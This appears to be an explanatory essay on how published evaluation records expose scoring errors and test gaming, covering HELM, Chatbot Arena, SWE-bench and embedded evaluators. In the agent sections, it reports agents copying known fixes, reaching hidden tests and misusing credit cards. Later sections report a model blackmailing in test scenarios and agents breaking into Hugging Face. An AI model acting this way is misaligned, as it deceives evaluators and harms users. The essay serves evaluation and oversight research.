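A grader can misjudge an answer even when the software saved it correctly. Even simple graders do this, for example when the code accepts only "12" and the system writes "twelve". Model graders can accept both forms, but they may also accept a confident wrong answer.

Suppose 300 of the 540 completed runs gave correct answers. The grader accepts 285 of these and rejects 15. It also accepts 39 of the 240 wrong answers. That makes 324 successes, so the reported score is 60%, although the true rate is 55.6%. Anyone who adds up the verdicts will confirm the 60%, and running the same grader again may well repeat its mistakes.

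People can check the grader by reading a random sample of the transcripts. In this example, 54 of the 540 verdicts (10%) are wrong, so a random sample of 29 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong verdict. Estimating how much the errors change the score takes a larger sample, because some of them cancel out. Reviewers also need the reference answer and the grading instructions. Even then, they may disagree about long written answers more often than election officials disagree about a cross on a ballot.

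Replacing the grader can change the score even when the AI system's answers stay the same. If a newer model graded the same 540 transcripts without mistakes, the score would fall from 60% to 55.6%. Unless the record includes the grading model and its instructions, readers could mistake a change of grader for a change in the system. Inspect can record both, and its converter copies them into Every Eval Ever.

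## What published AI evaluation records have shown

HELM, an evaluation project at Stanford University, publishes AI test scores with the prompts and answers used to calculate them. Outsiders have used these and similar records to explain why two evaluations of the same model gave different results, and to find agents that passed a test without doing the task.

### Running the same tests again

Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three small open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, and compared the scores with Stanford's item by item. To make sure they compared the same questions, they hashed each prompt with its correct answer and paired the records whose hashes matched. The pairing worked in 39 of the 42 comparisons.

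All three failures were on Entity-Matching, a test built from product listings. The item numbers matched, but the questions did not. HELM draws 1,000 rows from a table of product pairs, using a fixed random seed so that everyone gets the same items. But two versions of pandas, a popular program for handling tables, put the rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different pairs. Reordering Colorado's list of ballots would likewise change which ballots the state's dice rolls select. Batzner and colleagues confirmed the cause by running HELM with both versions of pandas; the older version reproduced Stanford's items, and the newer one reproduced their own.

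Among the records that matched, the largest gap was for Pythia on a test of reasoning from simple facts and rules. Stanford's records contained blank answers, all scored zero, but in the rerun Pythia gave real answers and got a few right. HELM cuts each answer on this test at the first line break, and the answers in Stanford's run began with one, so HELM cut everything. Stanford's run had apparently used the servers of the company Together AI, while the rerun used different software. The zeros were correct under the counting rule, so adding up the scores again would not have revealed the problem. Batzner and colleagues noticed the blank answers but needed Stanford's more detailed logs to explain them.

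On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the two sets of scores agreed for 92.2% of Pythia's records, 92.0% of Vicuna's and 92.7% of Falcon's. The models answered partly at random, so some disagreement is normal. When the chance of success *p* varies between items, with an average of *p̄*, two runs should agree on a share of

$$\bar p^2+(1-\bar p)^2+2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

For example, if a model's average success rate were 10% and all items were equally hard, two runs would agree on 82% of items. They would agree on 92% if the success rate varied across items with a variance of 0.05, with many items that the model almost never gets right and a few that it usually gets right. Batzner and colleagues consider the observed figures consistent with chance, though other small differences may have contributed.

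The settings for WikiFact called for five answers to each question, but Stanford's file of records had only one. One of the scores counts a question as solved if any of the five answers is right, and in the file this score was identical to the one-answer score on every item. The published five-answer score was presumably too low, since a model with a 10% chance on each try would succeed at least once in five tries 41% of the time.

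Smaller disagreements remained on several other benchmarks, mostly for Pythia. They could come from a different copy of the model or from differences in numerical precision, but the records were not detailed enough to show which.

Scores can also differ because two programs divide by different things. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It is

$$e^{L/N}$$

where *L* is the model's total prediction error and *N* is the length of the text. Some programs measure length in words and others in tokens, the word fragments that models process. For Llama 2 7B, Batzner and colleagues show that the same total error gives 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. Someone who saw only the two numbers would think that the model had become much worse.

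### How LLaMA lost 15 points

In 2023 users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how its staff ran three programs on the same questions to find out why. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Model | Original MMLU program | HELM | Leaderboard's program |
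|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The prompts differed slightly, for example in whether the word "Choices" came before the four options. The programs also differed in how they decided which option the model had chosen. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose the right answer is C, and the model gives 30% to "The", 25% to C, 20% to A, 10% to B and 5% to D.

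- The original program looks only at the four letters. C is the likeliest of them, so the answer is right.
- HELM lets the model write its likeliest token. The model writes "The", so the answer is wrong.
- The leaderboard's program compared the probabilities of the complete answers, each with its letter and its full text. If option C is six tokens long and option A is two, and each token has a 50% chance, A wins by about 5% to 0.4%. The answer is wrong again, unless the program corrects for length.

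The choice of program affected models differently. LLaMA 65B lost about 15 points under the leaderboard's rule and fell behind Falcon 40B, while GPT-NeoX gained seven points. A team that had copied LLaMA perfectly but tested it with the leaderboard's program could have concluded that its copy was broken.

The developers of the leaderboard's program later changed it to match the original, and Hugging Face began recalculating the ranking. According to its *Open LLM Leaderboard v1*, Hugging Face also released each model's inputs and outputs and let users discuss suspicious models, which then carried the label "Flagged".

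### Private tests at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, another public leaderboard, has no fixed questions. Visitors type in a prompt, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Arena score turns these votes into a ranking. On the usual scale, a model with score *R_A* should beat one with score *R_B* with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the time, and a lead of 11 points means winning 51.6%.

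Developers could test unreleased models on Chatbot Arena under false names without publishing the scores. No public list of these tests existed, so Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) compiled one from outside for *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and used the models' replies about their own identity to infer who had made them. They traced 27 private variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 to Google and seven to Amazon. Most other developers had one or two, and academic laboratories had none. A separate leaderboard for models that handle images had 16 more from Meta. The true numbers may be higher, because a sample can miss models.

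Like the clinic that left out 400 of its patients, a developer that tests many variants and publishes only the best score leaves out the other results. The published score can be correctly reported and still be too high, because choosing the highest of several scores favors scores raised by luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of their model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. With 27 identical copies and the same margin of error, the best score would be about 21 points too high on average.

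Singh and colleagues used a simulation to claim a much larger effect, but their paper gives inconsistent figures for it, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. The leaderboard's operators, now called Arena, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. They put the benefit of 50 private tests at about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and said it would fade as new votes came in. Their estimate seems roughly right for luck alone, since a score typically has an error of about six points after 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, and the luckiest of 50 scores would be about 14 points too high.

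Real variants also differ in quality. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1,059 and 1,097. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help a developer find its better version. That is reasonable if the public gets the same version, but in early 2025 nothing guaranteed this.

Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that its rules had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine for Cohere, where several of the paper's authors worked. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since Cohere competes on the leaderboard and Arena runs it.

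The paper also found that 205 of 243 public models had quietly stopped appearing in contests, although the official list of retired models contained only 47. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly and now keeps a public list of them.

Arena's policy on private tests has changed less. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, still lets developers test several variants in private and withdraw them. If a developer releases a model after testing it anonymously, Arena marks the score as preliminary until the model has collected enough new votes. If Arena publishes the score before the model's public release, the developer must also confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version still online in October 2026, keeps these rules.

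New votes are a good way to correct for luck, but the public still cannot see how many variants a developer tried or how the others scored. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score permanently. Arena says that anyone can audit the leaderboard with the data it releases. It releases only a fraction of the votes, so outsiders can test its method on those votes but cannot recompute the full ranking.

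Private testing also benefits developers because they can keep the prompts that visitors send to their models. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one variant to three, their share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They also trained a model on Arena data, which raised its success rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment does not show that a model would gain as much with human voters.

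### Passing the test without doing the task

SWE-bench measures whether AI agents can repair faulty software. The agent receives the code of a real project and a description of the fault. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs such evaluations, hidden tests check that the fault is gone and that everything else still works. The fault is known to be fixable because the project's programmers have already fixed it.

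SWE-bench was supposed to remove the later fix from the copy of the project that agents received. But transcripts of public leaderboard submissions, which the competing teams supply, showed that some agents had found the fix in the project's saved history. The repaired programs passed the tests, so neither the score nor the finished code would have raised suspicion. On Hacker News, members of the SWE-bench team called the flaw a bug and said they had corrected it. One said it seemed to affect only newer models, perhaps because their training had rewarded shortcuts, and that the team was making transcripts easier to access.

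The problem has returned in newer versions of the test. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by the AI developer Poolside, reports that the company found the same shortcut in its own evaluation on SWE-Bench Pro, a year after it was first reported there. Some agents also reached hidden test files, according to Daniel Vaughan's *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a programmer's summary of research by Zheng and colleagues. One warning sign was a correct repair by an agent that had hardly looked at the code.

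Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, published a similar audit in 2026. In 57% of the transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting, the agent found the existing fix on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In 9% it took the fix from the project's history. Cursor has a commercial interest in how coding models rank, so outsiders would need the transcripts to confirm these figures. If the figures are right, blocking the history alone would have prevented only a small part of the copying.

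A benchmark score is supposed to show whether the agent can repair a fault that nobody has solved yet. A copied answer is no evidence of that, although looking up a known fix can be sensible for a programmer at work.

Reading transcripts takes a lot of time. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, science, web browsing and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000, or less than $2 each, and produced 2.5 billion tokens of text. The average run has about 115,000 tokens, the length of a novel, although much of it is repetition because an agent usually resends the earlier conversation at every step.

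Kapoor and Stroebl used a language model to search the logs. They found that some agents had looked for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and others had misused credit cards while booking flights. A customer would care about the card misuse even if the agent booked the right flight. The model can make mistakes, so people should check the runs it flags and a random sample of those it doesn't. Kapoor and Stroebl published all the logs, so others can make these checks.

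METR used published runs to study whether AI repairs that pass the tests would be good enough for real projects. In a study published in March 2026, it took repairs written by five models from Epoch AI's records of SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench with checked items, and had project maintainers review them. The maintainers also reviewed the original human fixes, which helps show how strict they were. METR found that they would not have accepted many of the AI repairs that had passed. Those repairs were valid passes under the benchmark's rule, but the maintainers applied a stricter standard. Because Epoch had published the repairs, METR did not need to run the models again.

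### Questions that strong models get wrong

Records from many models can also reveal problems with the questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers by 444 models to over 160,000 questions. The archive includes many records converted from existing collections such as HELM.

They borrowed a method from school testing. For each item they calculated the share of models that got it right, and its "discrimination", which is the correlation

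$$r_i=\mathrm{corr}(x_i,\;s-x_i)$$

where *x_i* is a model's score on item *i* and *s* is its total score. A good item has a high value, because models that do well on the rest of the test usually get it right too. One MMLU item had a value of 0.84. Two others were near zero or negative, so some of the better models did worse on them.

A wrong answer key can make weak models appear to do better than strong ones on a question. If the question has four options and 90% of strong models choose the truly correct one, at most 10% can choose the option the key wrongly marks as correct. Weak models that guess will choose that option 25% of the time.

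The analysis covered 567 MMLU items answered by 66 models released before November 2023, and 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, answered by 72 models released after June 2024. MMLU-Pro had a smaller proportion of low-discrimination items, as its designers had hoped, but some of its items still discriminated poorly even though experts had reviewed them. Many of its items had also become very easy for the newer models.

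Low discrimination does not prove that an item is faulty. Even a well-written question cannot separate strong models from weak ones if every model gets it right. A sound question may also test a skill that the rest of the benchmark ignores. With only 66 models, an item whose true correlation is 0.2 will show a negative one about 5% of the time by chance. The method produces a list of questions for people to read, much as auditors can use unusual turnout figures to choose which polling stations to examine. OpenEval does not establish how many of the items are actually wrong.

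A test of simple deduction from the bAbI benchmark gave clearer evidence of a problem. A typical item says that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. Models that can make this deduction should do equally well whichever animal is the answer. But when researchers grouped the items by which models got them right, the groups largely matched the answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" formed one group, 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another, and nearly all the "mouse" and "cat" items were in a third. The scores therefore partly measured which animal a model tended to name. A program that always answered "wolf" would get about a third of the items right without any deduction.

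The same kind of analysis gave a more favourable result for MMLU-Pro. The main differences between models seemed to be in kinds of reasoning, such as multi-step calculation, more than in subjects such as physics or psychology. This fits the test's aim of demanding more reasoning than MMLU, but the labels for these differences are tentative because GPT-5 suggested them and the researchers then revised them.

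### Who released the records

Almost all the records that outsiders have been able to examine come from third-party evaluations:

| Records | Released by | Tests run by |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | Stanford | Stanford |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Hugging Face | Hugging Face |
| Chatbot Arena votes | Arena, in part | Arena, with public voters |
| SWE-bench leaderboard transcripts | Competing teams and SWE-bench | Competing teams |
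| SWE-bench Verified runs used by METR | Epoch AI | Epoch AI |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Kapoor and Stroebl | Kapoor and Stroebl |
| OpenEval | Its creators | Mostly other evaluation projects |

Only one of these seven sets, the SWE-bench transcripts, comes from teams reporting their own results, and many of those teams built agents around other companies' models. Every Eval Ever's database also has few results supplied by model developers. ByteDance, Google DeepMind and Amazon together supplied 385, less than 0.2% of the total. The scores that alphaXiv copied from papers presumably include many more reported by developers, but these scores are not records of individual runs.

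Without those records, outsiders can only run the test themselves and compare totals. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, did this for 25 models and published all their prompts and answers. Here are six of their results:

| Model | Developer's score | HELM rerun | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5 | 73.5 | −5.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 86.4 | 82.4 | −4.0 |
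| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 71.8 | 70.0 | −1.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.5 | 79.3 | −0.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 70.6 | 71.7 | +1.1 |
| Gemma 7B | 64.3 | 66.1 | +1.8 |

All eight closed models in the study, available only through a company's service, scored lower in the rerun than their developers had reported, by an average of 3.1 points. Of the 17 downloadable models, 13 scored slightly higher than reported. MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so gaps of four or five points are too large to be due to chance.

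Companies with closed models may have reported higher scores than HELM measured without inflating them. Some developers had tested internal versions that the public could not use. Mai and Liang also had to change their standard prompts for Claude, because Claude 2 accepted only a certain format and Claude 3 replied in full sentences instead of single letters. Outside evaluators' results also differ from each other. Another team had measured 65.2% for the Gemini model that HELM scored at 70.0% and Google at 71.8%.

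In one case, the developer disclosed its method, and the choice of method determined which model scored higher. Google announced 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, using a technique that lets the model reason before it answers, and compared this with GPT-4's score under the ordinary method. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7% under the ordinary method, below the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. Readers could discover this because Google had published both of its scores. For most of the other gaps, Mai and Liang could not tell whether the prompt, the model version or the grading was responsible, because the developers had not released the prompts and answers behind their scores.

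## Partial release of AI evaluation records, and who can demand them

Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold prompts and answers, because publishing full records can spoil a secret test, help a criminal or expose private data. But these reasons rarely apply to a whole file, so a developer can often release part of it.

### Reasons for keeping records private

A model that saw a question and its answer during training can pass that item without being able to solve similar ones. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers wrote new school maths problems to match those in GSM8k, a public benchmark. Accuracy on the new problems was up to 13% lower for some models in the Phi and Mistral families. A model that can solve 54% of a test's items and has memorised the answers to a random fifth of them would score about 63%.

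*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that openness also helps against leaks, because developers can filter known items out of their training data and outsiders can look for signs that they didn't. Filtering works only if developers choose to do it, so the objection still holds for a secret test. It is much weaker for MMLU, whose questions anyone can already download.

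Transcripts can also be dangerous in themselves, for example if they show a model explaining how to make a virus more harmful or breaking into a computer system. This is the best reason for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites this danger and commercial sensitivity as reasons the company cannot make all its safety information public. But a list showing that a model passed item 17 and failed item 18 is of little use to a criminal who doesn't know what the items are. Cruz and Aji suggest delaying the release of security tests or blacking out the reusable parts of an attack, though a reader may need those parts to judge whether the attack worked.

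Another worry is that rivals could use the outputs to train a cheaper imitation of the model, though if the model is on public sale, they can already buy as many answers as they like. They may not be able to buy its full step-by-step reasoning. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, notes that OpenAI shows customers only summaries of it. Leaving the reasoning out of a published transcript would protect the developer, but it could also hide evidence that the model got an answer by cheating.

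Some records contain personal or licensed material. *VANTAGE-Bench* (Bhat, Nayyar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI systems understand video, using footage from fixed cameras in places including San Francisco and Dubuque, Iowa. The researchers obscured personal details, released the material under a licence that permits only evaluation, and kept the leaderboard's answers secret. A licence can't stop a program from copying everything it finds online, though it may deter a large company.

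The cost of reviewing records is a stronger objection to releasing them than the cost of storage. At about four bytes per token, the agent logs that Kapoor and Stroebl published come to 10 gigabytes of text, which costs less than a dollar a month to store. But if a person needs five minutes to check each of the 21,730 transcripts for hazards and private data, reviewing them all would take about 1,800 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* points out that nobody has to repeat the runs, since the responses already exist. The remaining work is to convert, check and upload them, and to maintain a shared archive.

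Developers have one more reason, which they are less likely to mention: the records might show that the announced score was too high.

### What outsiders can check with less than the full record

Each kind of partial release supports some checks and not others:

| Release | Recomputation | Completeness check | Source check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict for every run, without content | Yes | Only with an independent list of runs | No |
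| Full records after the test is retired | Yes, but late | Only with an earlier list of runs | Yes, but late |
| Random sample chosen by outsiders | No | No | Yes, within sampling error |
| Full access for one evaluator | By the evaluator | By the evaluator | By the evaluator |
| Commitment to the items and planned runs | No | Yes, once the records appear | No |
| Signed or hardware-attested logs | No, unless the logs are public | Only if the system numbers every run | In part |

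Publishing only the verdict for each run, without the prompt or the model's output, is the easiest kind of partial release and usually the safest. Readers can recompute the total, try a different rule for counting crashed runs, and see whether two models fail on the same items, but they can't tell whether the grader was right.

Publishing only whether each answer was right or wrong can still reveal the answer key. If a developer knows the questions on a multiple-choice test with four options and can submit as often as it likes, it can answer A to every question, then B, then C. After those three rounds, it knows every answer. Whoever runs a test with secret answers therefore has to limit submissions or publish the item-by-item results only after submissions close.

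### A sealed exam

Cruz and Aji propose an annual event modelled on the mathematics and informatics Olympiads. Organisers collect difficult tasks from the public, choose a set, and publish a hash of the encrypted archive. Developers know rules such as the time limit and the maximum length of an answer, but not the questions or even the types of task. Each developer freezes its submission before any questions become known, and the organisers test every submission with the same software. They publish the scores first, then the tasks, scoring code and testing software.

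Freezing one submission would prevent developers from testing many variants and announcing only the best, as they could on Chatbot Arena. Publishing the tasks afterwards would let others find faulty questions. Cruz and Aji cite a corrected version of GSM8k to show how much such questions can matter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on the corrected version.

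The plan works best for models that developers can hand over. The organisers would test closed models through the developer's own servers, where they cannot see whether the developer has changed the model or added hidden tools. They could repeat a few questions to detect some changes. Cruz and Aji want to report results for closed models separately and label them as having weaker assurance. Their sample rulebook calls for releasing only aggregate logs for these models, so outsiders could not recompute the scores from individual runs. Many of the most widely used models are closed. The organisers would also need new questions for the next event, because the developer's servers would have received the old ones.

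Nobody had tried the plan when Cruz and Aji published it. A small set of tasks might favour some models by luck. The organisers' own software might also contain errors, and Cruz and Aji propose testing every submission again after any correction. An annual exam also can't help a customer who has to choose a model in the month it comes out.

### From 600 planned runs to 39 transcripts

A developer could get much of the same benefit at any time by combining a commitment with a random sample. In the benchmark with 200 items and three runs of each, 324 runs succeeded, 216 failed and 60 crashed.

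1. Before testing, the developer publishes a list of the 600 planned runs with a hash in place of each question. It also publishes the model version, the settings, the grading instructions and the counting rule, which treats crashes as failures.
2. After testing, on a date fixed in advance, it publishes 600 lines. Each gives the item's hash, the attempt number, the verdict and a hash of the transcript.
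3. Anyone can add up the verdicts and get 324/600, or 54%. Anyone can also compare the lines with the list from step 1. The developer can no longer drop the crashed runs and announce 60%.
4. Outsiders generate a random number in public, as Colorado does with dice, and use it to draw some of the runs.
5. The developer hands over the questions and transcripts for those runs. The recipients check them against the published hashes and grade the answers again.
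6. A transcript that the developer can't produce counts as an error. If there are too many errors, the recipients draw more runs, and if necessary they grade all 600.

Suppose the true score is 50% and the developer has marked 24 failures as successes. Outsiders drawing from all 600 runs would need 74 transcripts for a 95% chance of including at least one of the 24. But a developer that wants a high score has no reason to mark successes as failures, so outsiders can draw from the 324 reported successes alone, and 39 transcripts are enough for the same chance. One person could screen these for private data in a little over three hours, and they would reveal at most 39 of the 200 questions.

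In a test of dangerous abilities, the developer may prefer a low score, so outsiders should check a random sample of the runs marked as failures or crashes. If 24 of those 276 runs had really succeeded, a sample of 33 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

If the transcripts are hazardous, the developer can show them to a trusted evaluator in a secure room and still publish the 600 verdicts and hashes. Readers would have to trust the evaluator's grading, but they could check the arithmetic and completeness themselves.

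The protocol has a serious gap, since it cannot prove that the model wrote the transcripts or when they were written. A dishonest developer could run the whole test ten times before step 1 and submit the best set as if it were new. The best of ten sets would typically score about three points too high through luck alone. Closing this gap requires evidence from a computer that the developer doesn't control.

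### What a signature proves

A digital signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. A developer's signature on its own log adds little evidence that the log is true, because the developer could also sign an invented one. If an independent cloud company ran the model and signed the log, outsiders would have much better evidence that the runs took place, and when.

A log can have a valid signature even if the test it records was unfair. The model may have trained on the questions, the prompt may have contained hints, or the grader may have accepted wrong answers.

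In September 2026 Ansari reported that three major cloud services, Amazon's Bedrock, OpenAI's platform and Google's Vertex AI, did not sign evaluation results. He had examined their documentation dated May 2026. All three offered tools that test a model and report the results, though OpenAI had scheduled its tool to close in November. Customers, and anyone they showed the results to, had to trust that the report was honest and complete.

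The companies can probably do better. According to Ansari, Anthropic and Google already sign parts of their models' reasoning, which lets them recognise it when a customer's software sends it back. These signatures are meant for the companies' own systems, so they don't give outsiders independent proof of where a transcript came from.

Hardware attestation goes further by having a protected part of a computer measure the program and the model it loads, then sign a statement about them. An outsider can use this statement to confirm that a particular version of a model produced a particular answer. Google and Amazon sell computing services with this protection, but Ansari found that none of the four AI services in his survey offered it for ordinary requests to a model. He expects they could within two or three years.

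Zero-knowledge proofs, similar to the proofs Binance uses for its customers' balances, could show that a model gave an answer without revealing the model. Researchers have made them work for small models, but Ansari says they still take far too much computation for the largest ones.

Even perfect attestation of 600 runs would not show whether the developer had made another 600 and deleted them. The protected hardware would also have to number every run, so that deleting one left a gap in the sequence.

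### What the law asks for

The best-known rules for advanced AI mostly require summaries, and regulators see more than the public does.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring individual records. It is voluntary, but companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories must send the AI Office a report with the results of the relevant evaluations and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each one, or more if the Office asks. Signatories should also generally use independent outside evaluators.

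Five samples can show a regulator what a test looked like, but they are weak evidence for a score. Five runs drawn at random from the developer's 600 would include at least one of the 24 false successes only about 18% of the time. The Office's power to request more matters because it could ask for the 74 transcripts that a proper check requires. The public gets at most a summary, and the company may remove sensitive commercial information from it.

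California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require them to publish the records behind those summaries or to hire an independent auditor. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must explain the redactions as far as they safely can. They must also keep the unredacted text for five years, so an investigator could still find it later.

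OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to both sets of rules. The document describes how the company assesses and reduces risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control over its models. Readers can learn from such a document which procedures a company promises to follow, but they would need the evaluation records to check whether it followed them.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have imposed a stronger duty on developers to keep enough detail about their tests and results for a third party to repeat the procedure, though they would not have had to publish it. Later amendments brought the law, which takes effect in January 2027, much closer to California's.

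### What developers publish with a new model

Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a report on its abilities and risks that can run to hundreds of pages. Most of the evidence in these reports is summary scores, charts and selected excerpts. For example, Anthropic reported in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs in one fictional scenario. Readers would need the transcripts to see what Anthropic counted as blackmail.

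A developer that leaves items out of a test may still disclose enough for outsiders to calculate the range of possible scores on the full test. In August 2025 OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 items, and disclosed in a footnote that it had used only 477 of them. GPT-5 therefore solved about 357 items. Its score on the full test would have been 71.4% if it had failed all 23 missing items and 76.0% if it had solved them all. Anthropic reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500 items, so readers could not tell which model would have done better on the full test. A list of 500 results from each company would have settled the question, and keeping the results secret would have protected very little because the items were already public.

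Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their data. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold about half the time. Some of these differences presumably come from settings or counting rules, as in the LLaMA case, but readers need the records to find out.

### Evaluators inside the companies

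In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised the same, with "employee-like access". Later that month, leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

More than 100 researchers and other specialists quickly proposed conditions for embedding evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to control their own reports and disclose what access they had. Under these conditions, AI companies should not own the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.

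Anthropic's first choice, the consulting firm Accenture, did not fit these conditions well. Anthropic pays Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture may still do careful work, but it could lose other business if it upset Anthropic.

On 15 October Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement with METR, the nonprofit that had tested GPT-5.6 Sol. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), six METR staff received almost the same access as Anthropic's risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. This access may let METR look for discarded runs as well as read the ones Anthropic reports.

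OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine:

| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
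| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

The terms allow less access than an employee has. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce's project lasts six weeks (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may examine only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

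*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's rules for publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects those conclusions. This right is valuable because readers will at least know which claims they have to take on trust.

Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an employee mentions that a team ran a test ten times and reported one result. Apollo would have to find the other nine results or get OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

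Employees may be the best source on missing records, since a deleted run leaves no entry to inspect. Critics therefore object to OpenAI's limits on whom evaluators may talk to. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with anyone else. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

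Employees may also be afraid to report a missing record. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprint of a CNBC report. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. The dismissals could discourage others from speaking up whichever account is true.

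Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. He is right about the access, at least on the published terms. Parts of the programme could still produce better evidence than any system card. For example, METR will be able to sample recorded attempts from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within the agreed limits. This lets an outside organisation check the source records, but only those that OpenAI provides.

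All of these evaluators were invited by the companies, but government investigators and courts can compel a company to hand over records. By November 2026 the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the industry, and California was suing OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" of its systems. Either could bring out evaluation records that no evaluator has seen. But investigators often keep what they obtain confidential, and a lawsuit can take years.
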